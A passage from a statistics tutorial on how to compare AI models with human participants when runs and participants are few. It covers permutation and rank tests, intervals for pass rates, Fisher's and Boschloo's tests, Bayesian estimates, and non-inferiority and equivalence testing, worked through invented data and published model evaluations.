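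In large samples, shuffling the labels in effect divides each side's variance by the other side's sample size. The variance of the shuffled gaps is about s_M²/n_H + s_H²/n_M, but the correct variance is s_M²/n_M + s_H²/n_H. With 20 runs and 5 participants, the shuffled gaps would have a standard deviation of about 1.12 points, while the correct standard error is 1.78. *Permutation Tests at Nonparametric Rates* (2021) shows that the two variances agree only when the groups are the same size or have equal spreads.

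The Mann–Whitney test has the same weakness. If 20 runs all score very close to 12, and three participants come from a population that also averages 12 but varies widely, each participant is about equally likely to score above or below all the runs. In about a quarter of such studies, all three participants would fall on the same side, and the test would give p = 2/1,771, or about 0.001. Those studies would report strong evidence of a difference in ability, even though the model and the population have the same average.

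A *studentized* permutation test reduces the problem by calculating Welch's t for every split, instead of the raw gap, and counting how many values are at least as far from zero as the observed t. According to *Randomization Inference* (2024), this test is just as easy to carry out, stays exact when the distributions are the same, and is approximately right in large samples when they differ. In simulations from *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests* (2013), an ordinary permutation test on medians rejected a true null hypothesis up to 23% of the time at a nominal 5% level when the spreads differed. Studentizing brought the rate close to 5% in large samples, but it was still 8% to 15% in the smallest ones. With three scores on each side, the smallest possible p-value is still 0.10.

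The simplest protection for all these tests is to collect similar numbers of runs and participants.

### Normality tests and the bootstrap

Some researchers first test whether the scores look normally distributed, then choose between a t-test and a rank test. With five runs and eight people, a normality test will detect only severe departures from normality, so passing it is weak evidence that the scores are normally distributed. Höfler (2026), in *Robust tests should be the default, not the backup*, adds that choosing a test after looking at the data gives the researcher more than one chance of a significant result. Höfler recommends choosing a single test in advance that is less sensitive to outliers and unequal spreads.

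Höfler also defends rank tests by noting that, when scores are normally distributed, the Mann–Whitney test needs only about 5% more participants than a t-test for similar power. Its disadvantage is larger in very small samples. With five scores per side and a gap of two standard deviations, Colas and colleagues found a power of 68% for the Mann–Whitney test and 77% for Welch's t-test. The exact Mann–Whitney test has few possible p-values at that size, and the largest one below 0.05 is 0.032, so the test is stricter than the intended 0.05 level.

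The ordinary *bootstrap* draws new samples, with replacement, from the scores collected, and uses the spread of their averages to estimate uncertainty. These samples can't include scores that nobody got. The method also divides by n, rather than n − 1, when estimating the spread of scores, and doesn't allow for error in that estimate. For the invented data, the bootstrap's standard error is 1.43 points instead of 1.55, and a 95% interval based on it runs from about −0.3 to 5.3 points, compared with Welch's −0.9 to 5.9.

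Colas and colleagues' 2018 paper, *How Many Random Seeds?*, advises against bootstrap tests with fewer than ten runs, and their 2019 paper raises the minimum to 50. In *Same or different?*, Bittmann (2025) simulated groups of 15 to 200 and found that bootstrap intervals were consistently a little too narrow even at these sizes, while Welch's intervals had close to 95% coverage when scores were normally distributed.

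### How large is the difference?

The raw difference of 2.5 points out of 20 is the easiest effect size to interpret, because readers can judge how much 2.5 more correct answers matter.

*Hedges' g* expresses the gap in standard deviations, corrected because small samples tend to exaggerate this figure. With 11 pooled degrees of freedom, the correction factor is 1 − 3/(4 × 11 − 1) = 0.93, which reduces the uncorrected 0.77 to about 0.72. A rough 95% interval runs from −0.4 to 1.9.

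Pooling also makes g depend on the number of runs. If the evaluator collected 50 runs with the same average and spread, the pooled standard deviation would fall to about 2.0 points, and g would rise from 0.72 to about 1.22 without any change in the gap. *Always use Welch's t-test instead of Student's t-test*, a blog post by Lakens, recommends a version of g with a non-pooled standard deviation. For comparisons with people, dividing the gap by the participants' standard deviation is easier to explain, and it gives 0.64 before any correction, however many runs there are.

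*From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), a guide to evaluating AI agents that test computer security, recommends reporting Welch's test with Cohen's d (g without the correction) when runs are few. It suggests that d can indicate whether a difference is practically meaningful even in an underpowered study. But with n scores on each side, d is t × √(2/n), so it is as uncertain as the test result. Practical importance also depends on the task, and a raw difference in points, hours or errors usually shows it better.

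The Mann–Whitney count gives a third effect size, the chance that a random run beats a random participant. The estimate is 29.5/40, or 74%, with an approximate 95% interval from 45% to nearly 100%.

Some papers report this as *Cliff's delta*, which is twice the chance of winning, minus one, or 0.475 here. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025), a study of AI-written code, uses a common set of labels in which a delta of 0.474 or more is "large". The delta in this invented example is 0.001 above that cutoff. If one tie had been a loss, delta would be 0.45 and the label would be "medium", so the number and its interval are more useful than the label.

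### Choosing a test

The evaluator should name one main test before seeing the scores. The choice of test depends mostly on the claim and on how many scores the model and the participants each have. An evaluation with several models or measures also needs a correction for multiple tests.

| Situation | Suitable analysis |
| --- | --- |
| Only one run | Crawford–Howell test for whether the score is unusual for a person; one-sample t-test for the average person, treating the model's score as exact |
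| Only two runs or two participants | List every score and make no claim that depends on a p-value |
| Average run against average person, at least three scores per side | Welch's t-test and its confidence interval |
| The same comparison with clearly skewed scores | Welch's t-test with a cut-off of 0.01, and a plot of every score |
| One run against one person, or ratings where only the order matters | Chance of winning, with an exact Mann–Whitney test if the group sizes are similar and there are at least four scores per side |
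| Human results published only as averages and standard deviations | Welch's t-test |
| Each attempt simply passes or fails | A method for proportions |

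## Comparing success rates from a few attempts

Some tasks are graded only as pass or fail. Suppose the model attempts one such task once in each of five runs, and the eight participants attempt it once each. The model passes in all five runs, and three participants pass.

Welch's t-test, with a pass counted as 1 and a fail as 0, gives p = 0.011, which greatly overstates the evidence. The model passed all five runs, so its results show no spread, and the test treats its true pass rate as exactly 100%. But a model that passes 80% of the time would still pass five times in a row in about a third of studies.

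### An interval for one pass rate

The usual 95% interval for a pass rate comes from the normal approximation:

rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate)/n)

If all five attempts pass, rate × (1 − rate) is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. If none pass, it runs from 0% to 0%, and *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) points out that this implies certainty just because no passes were observed.

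The formula is also unreliable for pass rates near 0% or 100%. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) tested robot-control models ten times on each of 120 simulated tasks. It reports an uncertainty of about ±19 points for a pass rate near 90%, which would give an interval from 71% to 109%. The paper therefore treats single-task results as coarse indicators and recommends at least 100 attempts for conclusions about one task.

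Better methods identify the true rates that could plausibly have produced the result. The 95% *Clopper–Pearson* interval excludes a rate if it would produce a result at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, less than 2.5% of the time. A model with true rate r passes all five of five attempts with probability r⁵. Setting r⁵ = 0.025 gives r = 0.48, so the interval for five passes runs from 48% to 100%.

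The *Wilson* interval keeps the normal approximation but calculates the standard error from each candidate success rate r instead of from the observed rate. It includes every r that is within 1.96 of these standard errors of the observed rate. For five successes in five attempts, the lower limit satisfies (1 − r)² = 3.84 × r(1 − r)/5, which gives r = 0.57.

A Bayesian interval starts from a *prior*, a distribution that describes what the evaluator believes about the true rate before seeing the data. A uniform prior makes every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. After five passes in five attempts, the probability that the true rate is below r is r⁶, so the lower limit is 54%, the value of r at which r⁶ = 0.025.

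| Method | 5 of 5 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal approximation | 100% to 100% | 4% to 71% | 0% to 0% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 48% to 100% | 9% to 76% | 0% to 52% |
| Wilson | 57% to 100% | 14% to 69% | 0% to 43% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 54% to 100% | 14% to 70% | 0% to 46% |

The last three methods differ little compared with the width of the intervals. Five perfect runs are compatible with a model that fails nearly half the time.

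An evaluator who sees no passes may want to claim that the model can't do the task. That claim needs only an upper limit on the model's true success rate, r, so all 5% of the allowed error can go on one side. After five failures in five attempts, the limit is where (1 − r)⁵ = 0.05, which is 45%, so the result can't rule out a model that succeeds almost half the time. With 20 failures the limit falls to 14%, and getting it below 5% takes 59 failures in a row. The lower limit for a perfect record rises just as slowly. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robot evaluation, gives a lower limit of 83.2% for 20 successes in 20 attempts (two-sided, Clopper–Pearson).

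### How often the intervals contain the truth

Bowyer and colleagues tested these methods on simulated data, where the true rate is known. They drew 100 true pass rates evenly between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 in total, and they repeated the whole exercise five times. They then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate, which is its *coverage*.

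The normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true success rate less than 95% of the time at every sample size, and 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. When all true rates are equally likely, half of three-question data sets are all passes or all fails. The intervals for these data sets have zero width and miss the true rate, so coverage can't exceed 50%. With ten questions, two in eleven data sets are all passes or all fails, which limits coverage to 82%. Bootstrap intervals were also much too narrow. Wilson and Bayesian intervals had close to the intended coverage even with three questions, and Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single system.

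For the difference between two systems, the normal interval again contained the true value far less often than it should in small samples. An interval based on the t-distribution did better, but at the smallest sample sizes it was uselessly wide, at more than 100 percentage points. The paper recommends a Bayesian interval here, and a Bayesian model that allows for clusters when several questions share a passage or topic.

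The main simulations somewhat favored the Bayesian method because they drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method used as its prior, which guarantees correct coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions of true rates and found that Bayesian coverage was generally at least as high as that of the normal approximation, which is a weak benchmark.

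Averaging coverage over many true rates can also hide the rates at which coverage is low. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for as few as three runs, even when rates are near 0% or 100%. But suppose a model's true pass rate is 97%. The 95% Wilson interval for four passes in five ends at 96%, so it misses the true rate if even one run fails. All five runs pass with probability 0.97⁵, so coverage is only 86%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar low point of 89%, with 11 observations and a true rate of 95%, although Wilson coverage was usually within 2.5 points of the target. The coverage of the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval never falls below 95%, so it is safer when a claim depends on a model almost always or almost never succeeding.

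Newer simulations support the Wilson interval for single rates, but not all of Bowyer and colleagues' advice. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compared methods on samples of 15 to 100. When two systems answered the same questions, an older formula by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage than Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method and ran much faster. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for samples below 15, which rules out both five runs and eight people, though the simulations only loosely support that cut-off. An exact method such as Clopper–Pearson guarantees its coverage at any sample size, but its interval is wide.

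### Testing five of five against three of eight

*Fisher's exact test* is a permutation test for passes and fails. Eight of the thirteen attempts passed, including all five of the model's. Of the 1,287 ways to choose which five attempts were the model's, 56 contain only passes. A two-sided test also counts the results in the other direction that are no more likely than the observed one, which are the 40 choices with one pass and the one choice with none. The p-value is 97/1,287, or 0.075.

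The model passed all five of its runs, the best result possible, so with eight passes in total this test could not have given a significant result in the model's favour. If only two people had passed instead of three, p would have been 0.021.

This makes Fisher's test *conservative*, meaning that it rejects a true null hypothesis less often than the nominal 5%. With five runs and eight people, its false-positive rate is at most about 2.2%, whatever pass rate the model and the people share. This happens because the test treats the total number of passes as fixed in advance. *Fisher's exact test*, a page in the documentation for the Python library SciPy, explains that this assumption is false when an experimenter fixes only the group sizes. That is the case here, because an evaluator chooses how many runs and people to test but not how many will pass.

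*Barnard's test* and *Boschloo's test* let the total number of passes vary. The model can pass 0 to 5 times and the people 0 to 8 times, so there are 54 possible results. For any pass rate that the two sides might share, each test adds up the probabilities of all results at least as extreme as the observed one. The p-value is the largest sum that any shared rate can produce. Here, a shared rate of 50% gives the largest sum. At that rate, all 8,192 sequences of thirteen passes and fails are equally likely, and 296 of them give results at least as extreme as the observed one, so p = 0.036.

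The tests differ in how they measure extremeness. Barnard's test, in its common form, uses the difference in pass rates divided by its standard error. Boschloo's test uses the p-value from Fisher's test, according to SciPy's documentation. For these data, both measures identify the same results as at least as extreme as the observed one, so the two tests give the same p-value.

The other two tests have substantially more power than Fisher's. Suppose the true pass rates were 90% for the model and 40% for people. With five runs and eight participants, Fisher's test would detect the difference 22% of the time and the other two would detect it 39% of the time, which is still low for a gap of 50 points. Studies this small cannot reliably detect smaller gaps. *Physical AI* calculates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 attempts on each side.

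An evaluator who tried both kinds of test could choose between p = 0.075 and p = 0.036 after seeing them, so the plan should name the test. Statisticians have argued over the choice for decades. *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* (Fay and Hunsberger, 2019) describes Frank Yates's case for Fisher's approach. Yates held that the total number of passes reveals almost nothing about which side is better, so a test may as well treat it as fixed. He thought the alternative's extra power matters only to people who care too much about crossing a fixed cut-off. Most discussants of Yates's paper agreed, including Barnard, who had first suggested the alternative.

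Tests that let the total number of passes vary can also give strange results. In one of Fay and Hunsberger's examples, such a test gives p = 0.0496 when one group passes 5 of 9 attempts and the other passes 7 of 7. Adding one more attempt to the second group raises the p-value whether that attempt passes (0.051) or fails (0.17).

For a small evaluation, Boschloo's test still seems the better default, because its false-positive rate stays below 5% and with so few attempts there is little power to waste. Fay and Hunsberger suggest a close relative of it when power matters, and Fisher's test when speed matters. The report should also state how the software defines "two-sided". R Documentation's *Boschloo's test for 2x2 Tables* lists two definitions. Both give nearly the same p-value for Boschloo's test here, but for Fisher's test, doubling the one-sided p-value gives 0.087 instead of 0.075.

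### How large the difference could be

The model's pass rate is 62.5 points higher than the people's. *Newcombe's interval* builds a range for this difference from the two Wilson intervals. The lower limit allows for the model's true rate being lower than observed and the people's being higher:

lower limit = 0.625 − √((1 − 0.566)² + (0.694 − 0.375)²) = 0.09

The upper limit works the same way in the opposite direction and comes to 0.86.

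| Method | 95% interval for the difference |
| --- | --- |
| Normal approximation | 29 to 96 points |
| Newcombe | 9 to 86 points |
| Melded | −7 to 91 points |
| Bayesian, uniform priors | 4 to 79 points |

The *melded* interval, which Fay helped develop, combines two Clopper–Pearson intervals. It always agrees with the one-sided version of Fisher's test, so it includes zero here. Reporting p = 0.075 from Fisher's test next to Newcombe's interval will confuse readers, because the interval excludes "no difference" but the test does not.

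Whichever method the evaluator prefers, the true advantage could be a few points or more than 75. (The difference is usually a better summary than a ratio. Fay and Hunsberger describe a drug trial in which 67 of 69 treated patients and 10 of 63 untreated ones cleared a parasite. The treatment looks about 6 times better by the ratio of successes and 29 times better by the ratio of failures.)

### The probability that the model is better

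A Bayesian analysis can give the probability that the model's true pass rate is higher than the people's, which none of these tests do. With a uniform prior, the updated distribution, or *posterior*, for a pass rate is the beta distribution Beta(passes + 1, fails + 1). That gives Beta(6, 1) for the model and Beta(4, 6) for the people.

The model's true rate is below any value y with probability y⁶. Averaging y⁶ over the people's distribution gives the probability that the model is worse:

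(4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 × 9)/(10 × 11 × 12 × 13 × 14 × 15) = 0.017

So the probability that the model's pass rate is higher is 98%.

That figure depends on the prior. A uniform prior has the same effect as adding one imaginary pass and one imaginary fail to each side. A sceptic who expects both rates to be near 50%, and therefore near each other, might use a Beta(5, 5) prior for each side, which puts 95% of its probability between 21% and 79%. This has the same effect as adding five imaginary passes and five imaginary fails to each side, which is twice as many attempts as the model made.

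| Prior | Probability that the model's rate is higher | Average estimate of the gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform for both | 98% | 46 points |
| Beta(2, 2) for both | 96% | 36 points |
| Beta(5, 5) for both | 91% | 22 points |
| Uniform for the model, Beta(8, 2) for people | 92% | 25 points |

The last row describes an evaluator who knows of an earlier study in which seven of eight similar people passed the same task. The probability stays above 90% in every row, so the evidence for the direction of the gap is fairly robust to these choices. The estimated size of the gap is sensitive to them and halves between the first row and the third.

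All four rows treat the two pass rates as unrelated, so evidence that people find the task hard does not lower the model's expected pass rate. A prior could instead link the rates, or give some probability to their being exactly equal. These choices can greatly affect the result. *A Puzzle of Proportions* (2021) describes two popular Bayesian tests for comparing proportions that can lead to very different conclusions. *Not All Claims are Created Equal* (2019), a guide to statistics for language research, advises researchers to state their priors and, in most cases, justify them. With thirteen observations, the evaluator should also show the result under at least one less favourable prior.

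More data reduce the prior's influence and give a more precise answer. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) compares two programs for controlling a robot that makes pancakes, one with 15 successes in 18 attempts and the other with 11 in 17. With uniform priors, the probability that the first is better is 89%. With fewer attempts at nearly the same success rates (5 in 6 against 6 in 9), the probability is only 72%. With ten times the original number of attempts at the same rates (150 in 180 against 110 in 170), it is above 99.9%.

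*Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes that researchers declare a difference only when the two Bayesian intervals don't overlap. This rule is very strict. The model's interval (54% to 100%) overlaps the people's (14% to 70%), so researchers following the rule would not declare a difference, even though there is a 98% probability that the model's rate is higher.

### Why 98% is not one minus the p-value

One minus the p-value is 92.5% for Fisher's test and 96.4% for Boschloo's. Both differ from the Bayesian figure of 98% because the p-values are calculated on the assumption that the two pass rates are equal, while the Bayesian figure is a probability about the rates, given the data.

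The 98% is only the probability that the difference is in a particular direction, so it is also not the probability that the null hypothesis is false. Uniform priors give zero probability to the two rates being exactly equal, which means the analysis assumes some difference before anyone collects data.

Bowyer and colleagues mention a 1969 result by Altham, which shows that Fisher's test exactly matches a Bayesian analysis with very pessimistic priors. In this example, those priors give the model one imaginary fail and no imaginary pass, and give the people the reverse. The probability that the model's rate is higher is then 95.6%, which is exactly one minus Fisher's one-sided p-value of 0.044. Someone who reads a one-sided p-value from Fisher's test as the probability that the model is worse therefore adopts those priors without knowing it.

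### Several attempts per person, and scores

Suppose each of the eight participants makes four attempts at tasks of the same kind, and 12 of the 32 attempts pass. Treating the attempts as 32 separate observations would be pseudoreplication. The resulting Wilson interval of 23% to 55% is right only if everyone has the same pass rate. If three people pass every time and the other five never do, there are effectively eight observations, and the interval should be about 14% to 69%.

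A *hierarchical* model estimates where the data lie between these extremes. It gives each person a separate pass rate and treats those rates as draws from a population:

passes by person i ~ Binomial(attempts by person i, rate i)

rate i ~ Beta(d × average, d × (1 − average))

Here "~" means "is a draw from", and d describes how alike people are. With a large d, everyone's rate is near the average, while with a small d, some people nearly always pass and others nearly always fail. The analyst sets priors for d and for the average, and the software estimates both. Bowyer and colleagues used the same structure for questions in clusters, and it was the only method in those simulations with correct coverage at every sample size. With only eight people, the data provide little information about d, so its prior needs the same sensitivity check as the others.

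Google's *LearnLM* (2024), an evaluation of AI tutors, used hierarchical regression because each participant had talked to each system several times and each expert had rated each system several times. An analysis may not need to treat the AI's results as a sample from a population. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) compares a fixed set of AI outputs with human readers who vary, and one of its models is fitted to the readers' results alone.

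Bayesian estimates also work for graded results. *Don't Pass@k* replaces the beta distribution with a *Dirichlet* distribution, which covers several categories, such as fail, partial credit and full credit. The evaluator assigns points to each category and gets an interval for the average score.

For scores like those on the 20-item test, analyses commonly start with a prior that favours no particular average or standard deviation. The posterior for each true average is then a t-distribution, centred on the observed mean and scaled by its standard error. For the invented scores, the probability that the model's true average is higher than the people's is about 92%. The 95% interval for the gap is roughly −1.3 to 6.3 points, slightly wider than the −0.9 to 5.9 from Welch's test. An evaluator who knew from earlier studies how much people's scores usually vary on this test could include that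 in the prior and get a narrower interval.

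## Showing that a model is as good as people, or the same

The invented model's 2.5-point lead is not significant (p = 0.14), but as Altman and Bland warned, that is no evidence that the model performs at human level. Treating it as evidence would also reward evaluators for collecting less data. If a model's true average were 5 points below people's on the 20-item test, Welch's t-test would fail to detect the difference roughly 70% of the time with three runs, three participants and the spreads from the invented data.

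To show that a model is about as good as people, the evaluator has to swap the hypotheses. The null hypothesis becomes that the model differs from people by an amount that matters, and the evaluator has to reject it using the data.

### Non-inferiority and equivalence

Let D be the model's true average minus the people's. The *margin*, Δ, is the largest difference the evaluator would still treat as unimportant. For a claim of *non-inferiority*, the data must rule out that the model is worse than people by the margin or more:

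null hypothesis: D ≤ −Δ

alternative: D > −Δ

t = (observed gap + Δ) / standard error

With a margin of 2 points, the invented data give t = (2.5 + 2)/1.55 = 2.91. The one-sided test with 10 degrees of freedom gives p = 0.008, so the model is non-inferior to the participants at that margin.

*Equivalence* is a stronger claim, because the data must also rule out that the model is better than people by the margin or more. The standard method is the *two one-sided tests* procedure, or TOST. Donald Schuirmann described it in 1987 as a way to decide whether two versions of a drug reach the bloodstream to the same extent. At the time, many analysts declared two versions equivalent if an ordinary test found no significant difference and had an estimated power of 80%. Schuirmann compared that approach with TOST and found TOST better. Daniel Lakens's *Equivalence Tests* (2017) is a primer on the method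 for psychologists.

TOST runs the non-inferiority test and the same test in the other direction, and shows equivalence only if both reject their null hypotheses. Each test can use the full 5% level, because D cannot be both below −Δ and above Δ, so at most one null hypothesis is true. The p-value for equivalence is the larger of the two tests' p-values. With a margin of 3 points, the invented data rule out a deficit of 3 points (p = 0.003) but not a lead of 3 points (p = 0.38), so the p-value for equivalence is 0.38.

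A 90% confidence interval gives the same answers as these one-sided tests at 5%, because it leaves 5% in each tail of the distribution. For the invented data, the interval is 2.5 ± 1.81 × 1.55, or −0.3 to 5.3 points.

| Claim | Interval rule | Invented data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The averages differ | 95% interval excludes zero | −0.9 to 5.9: not shown |
| Non-inferior, 2-point margin | 90% interval lies entirely above −2 | −0.3 to 5.3: shown |
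| Equivalent, 3-point margin | 90% interval lies entirely between −3 and 3 | −0.3 to 5.3: not shown |

All three results are consistent, because the data rule out a large deficit but not a large lead. (Medical trials usually test non-inferiority at 2.5%, which corresponds to the 95% interval. The model would pass by that standard too.)

The claim to test depends on how the model will be used. Non-inferiority is enough if the model will replace a person on a task, since it would be fine for the model to do better. A researcher who wants to use a model in place of people in a psychology experiment needs to show equivalence, because a model that reasons better than the participants would give the wrong results.

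### Choosing the margin

In the invented data, the model is non-inferior at any margin above 0.3 points and equivalent at any margin above 5.3. An evaluator who picks the margin after seeing the scores can therefore always choose one wide enough to support either claim. The plan should set the margin in advance, and the report should give the interval so that readers can apply their own margin.

The best justification for a margin comes from the decision the result will inform. If a company would switch to the model as long as it made no more than one extra error per ten questions, the margin on a 20-item test is 2 points. Lakens likewise recommends starting from the smallest difference that would matter.

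As a further useful check, medical researchers keep the margin well below the established drug's advantage over a placebo, since otherwise a useless drug could count as "non-inferior". When a model is compared with people, the equivalent is the advantage of skilled people over unskilled ones. In the invented data, the three professionals averaged 15 and the other five participants averaged 9.4. With a margin of 5.6 points, a model no better than those five could be called as good as the professionals, given enough data. With a 2-point margin, the model must retain almost two thirds of the professionals' advantage to pass.

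Margins stated in standard deviations are harder to defend. One standard deviation of the participants' scores is 3.9 points here. It would have been larger if the evaluator had recruited a more mixed group, but the consequences of a wrong answer would have been the same.

Careless work can help a model pass in these studies, because tired participants or a test that is too easy can hide a real deficit. Margins also add up from one version to the next. If a model is at most 2 points worse than people, and its replacement is at most 2 points worse than the model, the replacement could be 4 points worse than people. Each new version therefore needs its own comparison with the human scores.

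### How much data these claims need

If the model and people are truly equal, an equivalence test can still fail because the observed gap happens to be too high or too low. For 80% power, each of these can happen 10% of the time. With n scores per side and the same standard deviation, s, on both sides, that gives:

n ≈ 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² × (s/Δ)² ≈ 17 × (s/Δ)²

A non-inferiority test can fail in only one direction, so 1.282 becomes 0.842 and the 17 becomes about 12. Allowing for the t-distribution raises the numbers slightly:

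| Margin | Scores per side, non-inferiority | Scores per side, equivalence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 standard deviation | 14 | 18 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 51 | 70 |

These figures assume a true difference of zero, the most favourable case for equivalence. If the model were half a standard deviation better or worse than people, showing equivalence within one standard deviation would take about 51 scores per side instead of 18. With five per side, the margin would have to be about two standard deviations, which is too wide for most purposes.

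With eight participants and five runs, the invented study had about a 20% chance of showing equivalence within 3 points, even if the model and people were exactly equal. The larger plan suggested earlier, with sixteen participants and twenty runs, would raise that chance to about 75%.

### Nine models against ten reverse engineers

*Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) used a non-inferiority test to compare AI models with skilled reverse engineers, who work out what a program does from its compiled form, without the source code. The study used two small programs, RPC and Secrets, and scored each write-up on seven yes-or-no questions about how well its author understood the program.

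The human results came from an earlier study with 48 participants. For each program, Doria and colleagues ranked the participants by score divided by time taken and used the ten highest as the reference group. They ran each of nine models five times on each program and compared raw scores, ignoring time. They used a one-sided Welch test with a margin of one point and adjusted the p-values because they ran 18 tests, one for each model on each program.

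| | RPC, mean ± standard deviation | Secrets | Non-inferior to the top ten? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 10 participants | 6.7 ± 0.5 | 5.5 ± 0.7 | |
| Middle 28 | 4.2 ± 1.1 | 3.3 ± 0.8 | |
| Bottom 10 | 1.7 ± 0.5 | 0.7 ± 0.5 | |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 ± 0.4 | 6.0 ± 0.0 | On both |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 ± 0.5 | 6.0 ± 0.7 | On both |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 ± 0.5 | 6.2 ± 0.8 | On both |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 ± 2.2 | 3.2 ± 0.8 | No |
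| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 ± 1.7 | 2.2 ± 1.5 | No |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2 ± 1.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 | No |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.2 ± 0.4 | 2.0 ± 1.2 | No |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 2.0 ± 0.0 | No |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 2.4 ± 1.5 | No |

The adjusted p-values for the three successful models were all 0.024 or lower. These models took about 11 minutes per program on average, while the top participants took 75 minutes on RPC and 47 on Secrets.

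The main planned analysis tested the "frontier" models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as a group. On RPC the three averaged 5.20, which is 1.5 points below the top ten. The lower limit of the one-sided 95% interval was −2.21, so the group did not pass (p = 0.889). On Secrets the group was 0.43 points behind, with a lower limit of −0.92, and narrowly passed (p = 0.029). None of the three models scored near the group's RPC average, since two scored close to 7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much older model, scored 2.2. Doria and colleagues also sorted the open-weight models, which anyone can download, into three groups by the hardware they need, and none of these groups passed on either program.

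Scores depended heavily on how a model received the program. Gemma 4 averaged 3.2 on RPC when it had to explore the program with software tools. When it received the whole program at once, translated back into readable code, it averaged 6.8 or 7.0, depending on the translation software, and was non-inferior to the top ten. A failure in the table therefore applies to a model used with a particular set of tools.

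### How far the result can be trusted

The one-point margin is generous for a test that compares averages. Doria and colleagues chose it because one point is a single question, and even strong participants sometimes missed one, but a whole group averaging one point less is much more serious than one person missing a question. The top ten missed an average of 0.3 questions each on RPC, so the margin allows a model to miss up to 1.3, more than four times as many. Their average and standard deviation imply that seven of them scored 7 and three scored 6. A model with a true average of 5.8 could pass, given enough runs, even though all ten people scored higher.

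If the tests are redone from the published averages and standard deviations with a margin of half a point and the same adjustment for 18 tests, only one of the six successful results remains significant, GPT-5.5 Pro on Secrets. The other five lose significance because five runs and ten people are too few to confirm the tighter margin. All three models still scored at least half a point higher than the top ten on Secrets and within 0.1 points of them on RPC. The one-point margin is narrow enough to separate the best participants from ordinary ones, because the middle 28 were more than 2 points behind the top ten on both programs.

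Selecting people by their performance on the same program affects the test in two ways. Some of the ten probably scored well partly by luck, which makes the test harder for the models to pass. But selection also makes the group unusually uniform, which shrinks the standard error and makes the test easier to pass. The test treats the ten as a random sample from some population, and it's hard to say which one. Doria and colleagues preferred this ranking to people's own descriptions of their expertise, and point out that in the earlier study self-described experts scored significantly higher on it than novices. They could have kept the ranking and avoided most of the problem by choosing the top ten on one program and comparing their scores on the other.

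It is also unclear whether all ten worked alone. The earlier study was about people working with language models. The main comparison ranks all 48 participants, but a later passage describes the reference group as the strongest unassisted participants.

Because RPC scores are capped at seven points, no model could have beaten the top ten by more than 0.3 points. The scores therefore can't show whether a model is better than these people, or whether a harder program would have separated the model from the people.

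GPT-5.5 Pro scored 6 in all five runs on Secrets, so the test treats its average as known exactly. This makes little difference, because the unadjusted p-value would still have been about 0.002 if its runs had varied as much as Claude Opus 4.8's. But the study ran every model at temperature 0, so the spreads may understate how much the models vary in ordinary use.

Two further problems affect the scores themselves. GPT-5.1 graded the models' write-ups, and it agreed with human graders on 94.5% of a sample of 200 judgements. At that rate it would make about 0.4 errors per seven-question write-up. If most of those errors favoured the models, they could inflate the models' scores by a considerable part of the margin. The programs' source code was also public before some of the models finished training, and Doria and colleagues say they can't rule out that models had seen it.

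The study gives good evidence that three models came close to the best of these participants on two small programs, and weaker evidence that the models matched those participants. Two programs are too few to support a claim about reverse engineering in general.

The same study includes an example of equivalence. When the tools returned original source code instead of reconstructed code, the three strong models' average on RPC rose by 0.27 points, with a 90% interval of 0.006 to 0.528. The whole interval is above zero, so the scores probably did improve, but by too little to matter, because the interval is also well inside the one-point margin.

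### When 15 tasks are too few

*Stateful CARS* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) compared AI agents with and without a safeguard that blocks invalid actions. The study had no human participants, but it shows how easily a non-inferiority test can have too little data. The agents handled 15 simulated customer-service tasks, and the non-inferiority margin, set in advance, was 10 percentage points in success rate.

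Four of the six variants of the comparison failed the test only because their intervals were wider than the margin. Two variants with the same set-up moved in opposite directions, one up 13 points and the other down 13, a difference of two tasks out of 15 each way.

Shihab and colleagues also pooled all six variants. The 90 pairs of runs reused the same 15 tasks, so they resampled whole tasks rather than single pairs. The average difference was zero, with a bootstrap interval from −8.9 to 10.0 points. The lower limit is above −10, so the safeguard passed under the rule as written. They still concluded that the sample was not enough to certify non-inferiority, which seems right. Bootstrap intervals are usually too narrow with so few tasks. If this is a 95% interval, one based on the t-distribution would start at about −10.7, and the safeguard would narrowly fail. A pass that depends on the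 choice of interval method is not secure. Pooling also hides how much the results differed between variants.

They estimate that a proper test would need 10 to 100 times as many tasks. Their data support the lower end of that range. One model succeeded on 7 of 15 tasks without the safeguard and 8 with it, and the outcome changed on five of the 15. With that much variation, a test with a 10-point margin and 80% power would need about 220 tasks.

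### Replacing one person in a small panel

Researchers often ask a few people to label the same items, for example to judge whether each comment in a set is offensive, and want to know whether a model could do the job. Usually there is no answer key, and the people disagree with each other.

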